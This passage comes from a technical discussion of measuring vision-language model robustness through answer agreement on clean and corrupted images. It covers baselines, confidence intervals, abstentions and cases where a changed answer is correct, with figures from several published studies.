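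Kappa has two weaknesses. If a model always answers "yes", both the numerator and the denominator are zero and kappa is undefined, so the tester has to report the constant answer separately. Kappa can also be unfairly low when the correct answers are unbalanced. Suppose "yes" is right for 90 of 100 questions, and a model answers all 100 correctly on clean images. On corrupted images it changes five "yes" answers to "no" and five "no" answers to "yes". Ninety of its answers stay the same, but its kappa is only 0.44. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions avoids most of this problem.

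Chance agreement can also be estimated for captions, even though they don't fall into categories. For yes-or-no answers, $p_e$ is the agreement the tester would get by pairing every clean answer with every corrupted answer, including those for other images. A tester can pair captions in the same way and average their similarities. This requires no extra calls to the tested model if every image gets the same instruction, such as "Describe this image".

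### Unrelated and blank images

If each image has its own question, the tester has to compute the unrelated-image baseline by asking each question about a different image, comparing the answer with the one for the original clean image, and averaging the similarities. Swapping existing answers between images doesn't work because the questions differ too. An answer about a bus's colour won't match one about a clock's time, whatever the images show.

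This baseline captures agreement that doesn't depend on the image. Some answers can be guessed from the question, such as the color of a banana. Stock phrasing also makes some answers similar, as with the two sentences about a dog on a sofa and a laptop on a desk. Encoders such as E5 can raise agreement further because they give high cosines even to nearly unrelated sentences.

In a blank-image control, the tester replaces the picture with a uniform colour or removes it. This eliminates all visual cues, but a blank image is so unusual that a model may respond as it never would to a photograph, for example by refusing to answer. Agreement with the clean answers then falls to zero, and the model seems to depend on image content when it may only be reacting to the missing picture. An unrelated photograph is usually a better lower baseline for an agreement score, because a corrupted photograph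 still looks like a photograph.

### Placing a score between the two baselines

With both controls, a tester can express a score as a position between them. Let $A$ be the agreement on corrupted images, $U$ the repeat-run agreement and $L$ the agreement with answers about unrelated images. One possible rescaling, offered here as a suggestion and not as an established measure, is

$$A^{*}=\frac{A-L}{U-L}$$

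A value of 1 means that corruption changes answers no more than a repeat run does, and 0 means that a corrupted copy is no more useful than a different picture. Three invented models with the same raw score get very different results:

| Model | Corrupted agreement $A$ | Repeat run $U$ | Unrelated image $L$ | Rescaled $A^{*}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
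| G | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

Model F gives inconsistent answers even on clean images, and corruption hardly increases the inconsistency. Model G gives similar answers to most images, which accounts for most of its agreement score of 0.80.

Kappa is the special case in which $U$ is 1 and $L$ is the chance agreement. Tan's study is a closer precedent. It divides the difference between ratings of two photographs of the same unchanged street (0.80 points) by the average difference between streets in the same city (1.19 points), which gives about two-thirds.

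The choice of baselines can change the result a lot. In Tan's data, single photographs of different streets differed by 1.57 points. When the score is computed from differences instead of similarities, two photographs of the same street score 0.49 with the identical repeat as the upper baseline and 0.73 with the invisible JPEG change. Tan measured these two upper baselines on a separate set of photographs, so the scores are rough.

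The rescaled score can also exceed 1. Suppose a model shown a clean image says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Two clean runs then agree 52% of the time. If blur makes the model always say "yes", the blurred answers agree with the clean ones 60% of the time, so the score is above 1. If $U$ and $L$ are nearly equal, the ratio is meaningless, and the tester should report only the two baselines.

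### A full set of controls in one study

The most thorough recent example is *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, August 2026), a simulated driving study of whether vision-language models that choose driving actions use the camera image at all. The researchers had reason to doubt it because, in their simulator, a rule that always chose to slow down crashed in 3.1% of runs, compared with 37.5% for a scripted controller that knew the true positions of the other vehicles.

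The models saw a road from above and chose between five actions: stop, slow, straight, left and right. For each frame, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the image:

| Input | What the comparison with the original action tests |
|---|---|
| The same frame again | the noise floor |
| A uniform grey image | whether the model uses the image at all |
| Random coloured pixels | whether it uses any of the content |
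| Another frame from the same scenario | whether it uses this particular frame |
| A frame from a different scenario | whether it uses the wider scene |
| No image, text only | whether the prompt alone is enough |
| The frame mirrored across the road | whether left and right swap as they should |

The study removes, replaces or mirrors images, so it provides baselines for an agreement score. To measure the score itself, a robustness tester would also need mildly corrupted copies, such as blurred or noisy ones.

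The researchers used a hosted service to test five models, each on 144 frames under every condition. The table gives the share of actions that matched the action on the original frame. Its last column, $U-L$, is calculated from the study's figures.

| Model | Same frame | Grey image | No image | Different scenario | $U-L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
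| Cosmos3 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best. It chose to stop on every grey image, every image of random pixels and every prompt without an image. These answers agreed with its answers on real frames 40% of the time because it also chose to stop on 57 real frames. Its actions on real frames varied with the distance to the vehicle ahead, with a median gap of 5.0 metres when it stopped and 26.8 metres when it slowed.

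MiniCPM-V-4.5 shows why a blank image is a poor lower baseline. Its action was to slow down on 142 of the 144 real frames, so a frame from a different scenario almost always produced the same action. Blurred frames would probably have produced it too, giving an agreement score near 1. But its actions on grey images never matched its actions on real ones, so a grey-image baseline alone would suggest that its actions depend completely on the image.

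The study's simple index of image dependence is one minus the agreement between a model's answers on the real frame and on the grey image. Kimi-K3 scored 0.77, but its answers also differed on 79% of identical images, so subtracting this noise floor leaves −0.02. Without the repeated frames, De Curtò and colleagues would have classified the model as using the image.

The researchers conclude that Kimi-K3 behaves like a random policy with respect to the image, which may go slightly too far. Its mix of actions differed between conditions by more than chance would explain ($p<10^{-4}$), so the image probably influences how often it chooses each action, even though single answers are almost unrepeatable. The result also depends on the settings, and the researchers don't claim that the model is inherently random. With a shorter output limit, 60% of the model's calls ran out of space before it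 answered. The longer limit fixed this but came with a required output format, in which the model answered almost at random. Whether the randomness comes from the model or the settings doesn't matter much for an agreement score, since a clean answer that the model can't reproduce is useless as a reference.

SmolVLM, a small model that the researchers ran themselves, gave the same action on 90% of frames when they replaced the road with a grey rectangle, but on only 10% when they removed the image. Its answers depended far more on whether an image was present than on what the image showed. A tester who used only the text-only control would have wrongly concluded that SmolVLM relies heavily on image content.

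Mirroring the frame tests whether a model uses the image to choose a direction, which the other controls miss. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose "left" on 50 frames and never switched to "right" on the mirrored copy. Cosmos3 chose a direction on 13 frames and never reversed it on the mirrored copy either. Both models use the image to judge distance but not to decide which way to turn.

De Curtò and colleagues also tested their index on an artificial policy that uses the pixels, which scored only 0.083 on mostly symmetrical frames. A low index therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the image, because a policy that uses the pixels can still choose the same action on a grey image as on most real frames. For this reason they rely mainly on Cramér's V, which measures from 0 to 1 how strongly the mix of actions depends on the condition. The artificial policy's V was 0.61. V can also mislead. One model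 scored 0.46 only because 54 of its 144 responses to grey images contained no readable action, and V was 0 among the readable responses.

The researchers ran all the hosted tests twice, thirty minutes apart, and reached the same verdict on each of the five models both times. Kimi-K3's adjusted index was 0.16 in one run and −0.02 in the other. Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. SmolVLM's index was 0.11 with the standard prompt, 0.53 with a minimal one and 0.00 when the prompt included example answers. Control runs therefore need the same prompt as the corrupted images.

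### Confidence intervals when many corruptions share an image

A benchmark with 200 images and 75 corrupted copies of each has 15,000 pairs of answers, but pairs that share an image aren't independent. If a photograph is hard for a model, the model will probably change its answer on many of the copies. Treating all the pairs as independent makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

Miller describes the same problem for questions that come in groups, such as 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages. For one Anthropic model, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points on that test, and a formula that accounts for the groups gave 1.62. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one.

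If every image has the same number of copies, the calculation is simple. The tester first averages the similarities for each image to get $\bar a_i$, and then computes the standard error from the $N$ image averages:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar a_i-A)^2}$$

The 95% interval is $A\pm1.96\cdot\mathrm{SE}$. Apart from a negligible correction, this is Miller's formula for grouped questions.

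The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey research, is the factor by which the grouping increases the variance. With $K$ copies per image and a correlation $\rho$ between copies of the same image, it equals $1+\rho(K-1)$. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the factor for 75 copies is 23.2, so the 15,000 pairs give about as much precision as 650 independent ones. For an agreement score of 0.80, the interval is about ±3.1 points, while the usual formula gives ±0.6. Using the same 15,000 calls on 1,000 images with 15 copies each would narrow it to about ±1.5 points, so adding images usually improves precision more than adding corruptions.

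Two models tested on the same images need a paired comparison. The tester subtracts one model's average from the other's for each image and applies the formula to the differences. This usually gives a narrower interval than comparing two separate scores, because the same images tend to be hard for both models.

Resampling is easier for the rescaled score, which combines three averages. The tester draws $N$ images at random with replacement, keeps all the answers for each one (clean, repeated, corrupted and unrelated), recomputes $A$, $U$, $L$ and $A^{*}$, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. De Curtò and colleagues resampled whole driving episodes 5,000 times, since consecutive frames resemble each other. Their combination of two models detected nearby obstacles with a balanced accuracy of 0.954 on 272 frames, with an interval of 0.895 to 0.990.

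These methods need enough images. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups, below which the standard formula tends to understate the error. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the grouping. All of these intervals show how much the score might change with other photographs, but not with other corruptions.

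## When a changed answer is the right response

Every agreement score assumes that the corruption leaves the correct answer unchanged, and control runs don't test this assumption. If the corruption does change the correct answer, a model can answer correctly on both images and still get a lower score.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state a similar assumption for image classifiers. They write $\mathcal{O}$ for a labelling oracle, which stands for human judgment. It gives each input its true label, or the symbol $\bot$ if the input has no sensible label. Applied to questions about images, the assumption reads

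$$\mathcal{O}\big(T_{c,s}(I),q\big)=\mathcal{O}(I,q)$$

for every image $I$, question $q$, corruption $c$ and severity $s$. A perfect model would repeat its answer when the equation holds, give a new answer when the correct answer has changed, and say that it can't tell when the corrupted image no longer shows enough. Its agreement score would equal the share of pairs for which the equation holds. If corruption hides the answer in a fifth of the pairs, the perfect model scores 0.80, while a model that always gives the same reply scores 1.0.

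### Which corruptions keep the answer

No corruption keeps the correct answer for every question, but some are much safer than others. This is a rough sorting of MMCBench's corruptions for ordinary photographs, based on judgment and not on a test with people:

| Effect on the correct answer | Corruptions | Questions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Usually keeps it | Light noise, light JPEG compression, moderate changes in brightness, contrast or gamma | Small print, "Is it day or night?" |
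| Depends on the question | Rotation, shear, scaling, local warping, saturation, pixelation, light blur, snow, frost, fog, edge drawing | "Is the shelf level?", "What colour is the car?", "What does the sign say?", "What is the weather like?" |
| Can remove the evidence | Cutout, coarse dropout, jigsaw, heavy blur, heavy noise, heavy spatter | Almost any question about a detail |

Cutout blanks out part of the picture. Covering one of three oranges makes the original count wrong, while covering a patch of wall doesn't affect it. So the type of corruption alone doesn't determine whether an answer is still correct. MMCBench's captions are harder to judge than answers to single questions because the instruction asks for as much detail as possible, so almost any visible change affects some part of a good caption.

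The effect of a corruption depends on the question. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the same corruptions on several tests. Defocus blur lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, from 77.89% to 54.18% on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture. On ScienceQA's image questions, which cover school science, accuracy fell only from 79.28% to 75.66%. Some of the blurred text was probably unreadable for people too, in which case an unchanged answer would have been a lucky guess.

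### When the model says that it can't tell

If a blurred photograph no longer shows what a sign says, the best answer is "I can't read the sign." This differs from the model's answer on the clean image, so it lowers the agreement score as much as an invented answer would.

MiniGPT v2's last place in MMCBench may partly reflect justified refusals, since Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model's tendency to avoid captioning corrupted images. They don't say how often it did so, or on which images. If the model had refused only when the picture was too damaged, it should have done much better under light corruption. But on random images, its text-text score rose only from 1,318 under heavy corruption to 1,381 under light corruption, while the top model on that measure, InstructBLIP with Vicuna 13B, gained 151 points. MiniGPT v2 therefore probably refused many pictures that people could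 have described easily, which is a weakness. However, its total would look much the same if every refusal had been justified.

*HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a test built from news photographs, has the same problem with accuracy. Its robustness task applies Gaussian blur, motion blur, added noise, JPEG compression and coarse salt-and-pepper noise to the images, and asks the model about people in them. The prompt tells the model to reply "Uncertain" if the corruption hides critical evidence, but the scoring rules count "Uncertain" as incorrect because the task requires an answer based on the image. The reply is not penalized on the separate measures of bias and harmful content. A model that follows the instruction therefore lowers its robustness score, which is its relative accuracy.

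The 15 models in HumaniBench kept between 54% and 78% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images. GPT-4o fell from 65.85% to 40.80%, so it kept 62% and ranked tenth. The results table doesn't show how many of the lost answers were "Uncertain". Suppose 12 of the 25 lost points came from "Uncertain" answers to questions that people couldn't answer from the corrupted images either. Excluding those questions, GPT-4o would have kept 40.80 out of 53.85 points, or 76%, which would rank second if the other models' figures stayed the same.

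Some HumaniBench questions ask about a person's gender or ethnicity, and "Uncertain" may be the best answer to those even for a sharp photograph. An agreement score counts a match if the model answers "Uncertain" for both the clean and corrupted images, but a mismatch if it does so only for the corrupted one.

### When the corruption changes what the question is about

Adding synthetic fog to a photograph of a sunny street changes the correct answer to "What is the weather like?" A model that answers "sunny" for the clean image and "foggy" for the corrupted one is right both times, but its agreement score falls because the answers differ. Mentioning the fog is likely to lower MMCBench's image-text score too.

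In other cases, the correct answer is unclear. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a red bus in a photograph that has lost nearly all its colour to corruption. "Grey" describes the picture, "red" describes the bus, and "I can't tell" is probably the safest reply. A tester who wants to know how well the model works with a bad camera is interested in the bus's actual colour. But a model that still answers "red" must have relied on either a trace of colour or what it learned about buses in training, and the agreement score is 1 in both cases.

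The simplest remedy is to match questions to corruptions, for example by leaving colour questions out of the saturation test and questions about left and right out of tests with large rotations. This takes little work if the questions are already labelled by type, but it isn't possible if every image gets the same general instruction, such as a request for a caption.

### When the clean answer was the wrong one

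If the model answers wrongly on the clean image and correctly on the corrupted one, as with the clock in the five-image example, agreement falls while accuracy rises. Xing and colleagues report a related finding, which they call the visual quality paradox, that a model can do better on images that people consider worse.

They tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B with Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog. The table gives accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over the five corruptions, calculated from their results. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about pictures.

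| Model | MathVista, clean | MathVista, corrupted | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 23.3 | 24.4 | 58.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.5 | 28.0 | 63.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 | 57.0 | 77.9 | 63.9 |

Both LLaVA models did slightly better on corrupted MathVista images. LLaVA-v1.6 gained the most, rising from 26.5% to 30.7% under fog. All three models got worse at reading text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B didn't improve on any test under any corruption.

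A net gain of 4.2 points means that at least 4.2% of the answers changed from wrong to right, and each of those changes lowers an agreement score. The true share is probably higher, since other answers presumably changed from right to wrong. Xing and colleagues report only totals, not changes per question. Bench-C, a corruption benchmark, counts wrong-to-right changes directly.

Xing and colleagues suggest that corruption can make a model concentrate on the relevant part of the image. They measured how widely LLaVA-v1.5's attention spread over ScienceQA images, relative to its attention when asked for a general description. Corruption generally narrowed the spread, and stronger corruption narrowed it further. But narrower attention evidently isn't enough to produce better answers, because the model's average accuracy on ScienceQA's image questions didn't rise. It was 64.85% on clean images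 and 64.56% over the five corruptions, with small gains from noise and blur and losses from snow and fog.

Chance may explain part of the effect. Suppose each question has four options, right and wrong answers are equally likely to change, and a changed answer lands on one of the other three options at random. With a clean accuracy of $p$, the average effect of each change on accuracy is

$$\frac{1-p}{3}-p$$

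which is zero at $p=0.25$. A model that is right about a quarter of the time, as the LLaVA models were on MathVista, loses almost nothing when its answers change at random. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right 61.6% of the time and had much more to lose. MathVista also has questions without options, so this is only a rough guide.

The smallest gains may be noise. On MathVista's usual 1,000-question test split, the 1.08-point average gain of LLaVA-v1.5 is about 11 questions. Clean scores also vary within the study. On the reasoning tasks of MME, another benchmark, the clean score of LLaVA-v1.5 is 357.85 in one table and 316.43 in another, a bigger gap than any of the five corruptions caused in the first table. The fog result for LLaVA-v1.6 is harder to dismiss as noise, but it is the largest of 15 MathVista comparisons. The study shows that a changed answer can be an improvement, but not that corrupting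 images reliably produces better answers.

### Models that are too stable

If a model keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed, its stability is a fault. Tramèr and colleagues call inputs that expose this fault invariance adversarial examples, following earlier work by Jacobsen and colleagues (2019). The input $x^*$ is a slightly altered copy of $x$ that meets three conditions:

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\notin\{\mathcal{O}(x),\bot\},\qquad \lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

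The model gives the same answer even though people now label the input differently, and the change to the input is no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly stable classifier still reads it as a 3.

They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which researchers had built classifiers that resisted fairly large changes. For 87% of the test images, one classifier gave the correct answer and was mathematically guaranteed to keep that answer however an attacker altered the pixels, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its agreement score on those images would be perfect for any changes within that limit.

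Tramèr and colleagues then altered 100 digits within the same limit, once with an automatic method and once by hand, and asked people to label the results. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit, which happened for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones. The guaranteed classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatic set and 12% of the manual set. If these figures cover the same images, a classifier that never changed its answer would get almost the same results (63% and 12%).

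Among the classifiers tested, the more robust ones disagreed with people more often on images altered in ways that changed their meaning. Even training a classifier to resist very small changes made it do worse on these images than an undefended one. The paper attributes this to how researchers measure the size of a change. A limit loose enough to cover harmless changes also allows some that alter the meaning, so a classifier that ignores every change within the limit will ignore those too.

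Their evidence comes from small images of digits and from alterations designed to change the label. Blur and noise rarely turn a 3 into a 5 and are more likely to make the digit unreadable, which the definition above doesn't cover. For vision-language models, the practical risk is that a developer who selects models by their agreement score will favour those that keep answering when the image no longer supports an answer.

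### Tests in which the answer has to change

CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020, distinguishes invariance tests from directional tests. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter and expects the same output. MMCBench borrows one of these tests for its text corruptions, adding a random user name and a web link to a caption. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should matter and expects the output to move in a known direction. For example, if the tester adds an insult to the end of a customer's message to an airline, a model that rates the message's mood shouldn't rate it as more positive.

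An agreement score is an average over invariance tests. Directional tests for images could include the following:

- Remove one of three oranges, and the count should fall to two.
- Turn a red car blue, and the colour in the answer should change.
- Mirror the picture, and left and right should swap, as in the driving study by de Curtò and colleagues.
- Blur the picture in steps, and the model's stated confidence shouldn't rise.

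The last test doesn't require a correct answer, but the LLaVA results suggest that it would sometimes fail for harmless reasons. The others require someone to edit the images or know which questions the edit affects.

Photographs can replace edits. *NaturalBench* (2024) pairs each question with two natural photographs that have different correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong at least once. A tester can combine this with an agreement test by choosing, for each image $I_i$, a second image $J_i$ for which the same question has a different answer. One possible score, offered here as a suggestion, is

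$$P(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(I_i,q_i),f(T(I_i),q_i)\big)\cdot\Big(1-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(I_i,q_i),f(J_i,q_i)\big)\Big)$$

With exact match as the similarity, a model earns a point only if its answer stays the same on the corrupted image and differs for the second image. A model that always answers "yes" has an agreement score of 1 and a $P$ of 0. The control run with unrelated images is less strict because two random street photographs may both show a red bus, and repeating "red" is then correct.

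The pairs need some labelling, because someone has to confirm that the correct answers for the two images differ, although they don't have to write the answers down. $P$ doesn't measure whether either of the model's answers is right, so a model that calls a cat a dog and a dog a cat can still get a perfect score.

### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to show people both the clean and corrupted images and keep only the pairs that get the same answer. Different people should see the two versions, since someone who has seen the clean image will remember it. The 70% rule of Tramèr and colleagues is a usable way to decide when people agree, and all of their clean digits passed it.

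Having people check whether each corrupted image still shows the answer reintroduces the human work that agreement scores are meant to avoid. With 1,000 images, 75 corrupted versions of each and three people per version, it takes 225,000 judgments. Checking a sample of 50 images for each of the 75 settings takes 11,250, but this only identifies settings that tend to remove the answer, not the individual images that lost it. Human filtering can also remove fair tests, because a very dark photograph may look black to a person and still contain pixel differences that a model can use.

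**Scoring abstentions separately.** The tester can sort each corrupted answer into same, changed or abstained (the model declined to answer), and report the three shares. These shares are much more informative if people have also marked which pairs are answerable. In this invented example, a tester asks each of two models 1,000 questions about corrupted images, 700 of which people could still answer.

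| | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: same, changed, abstained | 585, 65, 50 | 600, 100, 0 |
| Unanswerable: same, changed, abstained | 30, 30, 240 | 150, 150, 0 |
| Plain agreement score | 0.615 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on answerable questions that the model answered | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Abstentions on answerable questions | 7% | 0% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 80% | 0% |

Model J has the higher plain score only because it guesses when corruption hides the answer, and half of those guesses match its answers on the clean images. Agreement among answered questions can also mislead, because a model can raise it by answering only the easiest questions, so the tester has to report abstention rates beside it.

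Abstentions also take some work to detect. A text pattern will find "Uncertain" but may miss "The image is too blurry to say", so free-form answers probably need a judge model. A prompt that offers "Uncertain" as an option makes detection easier, but it may lead the model to abstain more often.

The easiest fix is to use only corruptions mild enough that people can still answer almost every question. The limit on severity has to be lower for questions about reading text than for questions about large objects. With this limit, the score no longer covers the badly damaged images on which a robust model would be most useful.

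No single limit on the size of a change to an image can guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original that changed it by the same overall amount. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. They also prove that building a distance measure that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as labelling the images perfectly. With such a measure, a program could classify any new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled one. A severity limit is therefore a rule of thumb that people have to check on a sample of images.

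**Checking only the answers that changed.** None of these repairs helps when the clean answer was wrong and the corrupted one right, because the question is answerable and the model didn't abstain. A person has to look at the clean image and decide which answer is correct. If the answer changed in 15% of 75,000 pairs, that means 11,250 checks instead of 75,000. This shows how many changes were improvements, but it leaves the unchanged answers unchecked.

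## Consistent wrong answers, and whether stable answers are more often right

An agreement score counts every unchanged answer in the model's favour, including wrong ones. How well a high score indicates accuracy therefore depends on how often the unchanged answers are right, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### What agreement guarantees about accuracy

Suppose that each question has one correct answer, that the corruption doesn't change it, and that the tester compares answers by exact match. Every pair of answers then falls into one of five groups:

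| Clean answer | Corrupted answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | $a$ |
| right | wrong | $b$ |
| wrong | right | $g$ |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | $w$ |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | $d$ |

The agreement score is $c=a+w$, the clean accuracy is $a+b$ and the corrupted accuracy is $a+g$. The two accuracies differ by $b-g$, and the five shares add up to 1, so

$$\big|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}\big|=|b-g|\;\le\;b+g+d\;=\;1-c$$

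If a model's agreement score is 0.95, corruption can't have changed its accuracy by more than five percentage points in either direction. A tester can establish this limit without labels. But the score doesn't measure how accurate the model is, since a model that gets every clean image right and one that gets every clean image wrong can both score 0.95.

The limit fails if the similarity function treats a right answer and a wrong one as the same, for example when a lenient judge matches "two people" with "three people". It also doesn't apply to average cosine similarity, which can stay high when a few answers change completely.

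A tester who does have some labels can also work out how many consistent wrong answers there must be. Since $a$ can't exceed either accuracy,

$$w=c-a\;\ge\;c-\min\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}},\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}\big)$$

If a model gives the same answer to the clean and corrupted versions of 80% of images, and is right on 60% of the corrupted versions, then it gives the same wrong answer to both versions of at least 20% of images. Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa doesn't remove these cases, because a model that makes the same mistake twice for the same reason isn't agreeing by chance.

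### How Bench-C selects its questions

The best data on how often models repeat their mistakes come from Bench-C, a test set introduced in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. Each of its 849 questions has a clean image and 95 corrupted copies (19 corruptions at five severities), which gives 80,655 corrupted pairs for each of the 13 models.

The questions aren't a natural sample. The researchers began with 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks and had three small models answer each one on all the corrupted copies. For each corruption, they measured how much a model's answer varied over the five severities. If $\pi_k$ is the share of severities at which the model chose option $k$ out of $K$, the variation is

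$$\frac{K}{K-1}\Big(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\Big)$$

A model that gives the same answer at every severity scores 0. One that chooses B three times and C twice on a four-option question scores 0.64.

The researchers kept only the 1,750 questions on which all three small models changed their answers at least once as severity changed. They ranked these by the sum of the average variation in the answers and a score for how much the image and question differed from those already chosen, then kept the 849 with above-average totals. The selection favours maps, charts and web pages over simple scenes.

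This filter removes questions that the small models always got right or always got wrong in the same way. Bench-C therefore can't show how common consistent wrong answers are in ordinary use, and its researchers warn against reading its figures as real-world frequencies. Unlike MMCBench's hard images, Bench-C's questions weren't selected using models that also appear in the ranking.

### How often the repeated answer was wrong

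Averaged over all 13 models, the pairs divide as follows:

| Clean answer | Corrupted answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 39.9% |
| right | wrong | 12.0% |
| wrong | right | 4.8% |
| wrong | wrong | 43.2% |

The last row combines repeated mistakes with pairs of different mistakes, but the average agreement score separates them. On average, the 13 models gave the same answer on 76.2% of pairs. They were right both times on 39.9% of pairs, which leaves 36.3% of all pairs as consistent wrong answers, or nearly half of the pairs that agreed. Only 6.9% of pairs had two different wrong answers.

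On these questions, right answers were hardly more stable than wrong ones. The model kept its clean answer on 76.8% of corrupted copies when that answer was right and on 75.6% when it was wrong. Answers that didn't change under corruption were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 52.0% for all clean answers, so a tester could learn almost nothing about whether an answer was correct from its stability.

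The selection probably explains part of this, because the filter was most likely to remove easy questions, on which models are both stable and right.

The models also differ a great deal. This table shows six of the 13. The last column is the minimum from the second inequality above, so the true shares may be higher.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Agreement $c$ | Limit on the change, $1-c$ | Actual drop | Consistent wrong answers, at least |
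|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | 31.1% | 0.796 | 20.4 points | 4.1 points | 49% |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1% | 40.0% | 0.737 | 26.3 points | 4.0 points | 34% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | 41.6% | 0.800 | 20.0 points | 4.9 points | 38% |
| Idefics3 | 56.1% | 46.6% | 0.707 | 29.3 points | 9.4 points | 24% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 59.4% | 50.4% | 0.798 | 20.2 points | 8.9 points | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 55.2% | 0.753 | 24.7 points | 11.5 points | 20% |

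Emu3-Chat had the lowest clean accuracy of all 13 models and the third-highest agreement score. In at least 49% of its pairs, it gave the same wrong answer to the clean and corrupted images. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on both clean and corrupted images but came ninth on agreement, so a tester without labels who relied on agreement would have preferred Emu3-Chat.

Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and clean accuracy is only 0.19. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be from about −0.4 to 0.7.

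Agreement doesn't rank the models by how much accuracy they lose either. The rank correlation between high agreement and a small drop in accuracy is 0.02. All 13 drops are within the $1-c$ limit, but they range from about a seventh to just under half of it, so the limit is too loose to order the models. Falcon2-VLM had the smallest drop and the second-lowest agreement score, so many of its answer changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

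### Weaker support for an unchanged answer

If a model's option probabilities on a multiple-choice question are available, they show how strongly it favoured its answer. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.90 on the clean image and 0.45 on the blurred one, where the next most likely option gets 0.35. The answer hasn't changed, but a little more blur might change it.

The Bench-C researchers summarise such shifts in the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS). It combines two quantities, both calculated from the probabilities $p_k$ that the model assigns to the $K$ options. The first is normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is spread evenly:

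$$H(p)=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

The second is the gap between the model's confidence and the truth. With $y$ as the correct option,

$$G(p,y)=\Big|\,\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k p_k=y\big]-\max_k p_k\Big|$$

A right answer given with probability 0.9 has a gap of 0.1, and a wrong answer given with probability 0.9 has a gap of 0.9. Let $\Delta H$ and $\Delta G$ be the changes from the clean to the corrupted image, and let $[x]_+$ be $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

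$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta G-[\Delta G]_+[-\Delta H]_+-[\Delta H]_+[-\Delta G]_+$$

The first term raises the score when the gap shrinks and lowers it when the gap grows. The second lowers the score further if the gap grows while the probabilities become more concentrated, which typically means the model has become more confident in a wrong answer. The third reduces the increase if the gap shrinks but the model becomes less decisive. RAS ranges from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

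In these three invented cases, each question has four options and A is correct:

| Probabilities on the clean image (A, B, C, D) | On the corrupted image | Agreement | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | −0.56 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 | +0.20 |

In the first case, the model keeps a right answer but with much less confidence. In the second, it becomes more confident in a wrong answer. In the third, it corrects a wrong answer, though with low confidence. An agreement score counts the first two as full agreement and the third as none, even though only the third is an improvement.

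On Bench-C, the confidence gap grew in about 51% of pairs and shrank in about 37%. In 22.6% of pairs, the gap grew while the probabilities became more concentrated, so overconfidence under corruption isn't rare.

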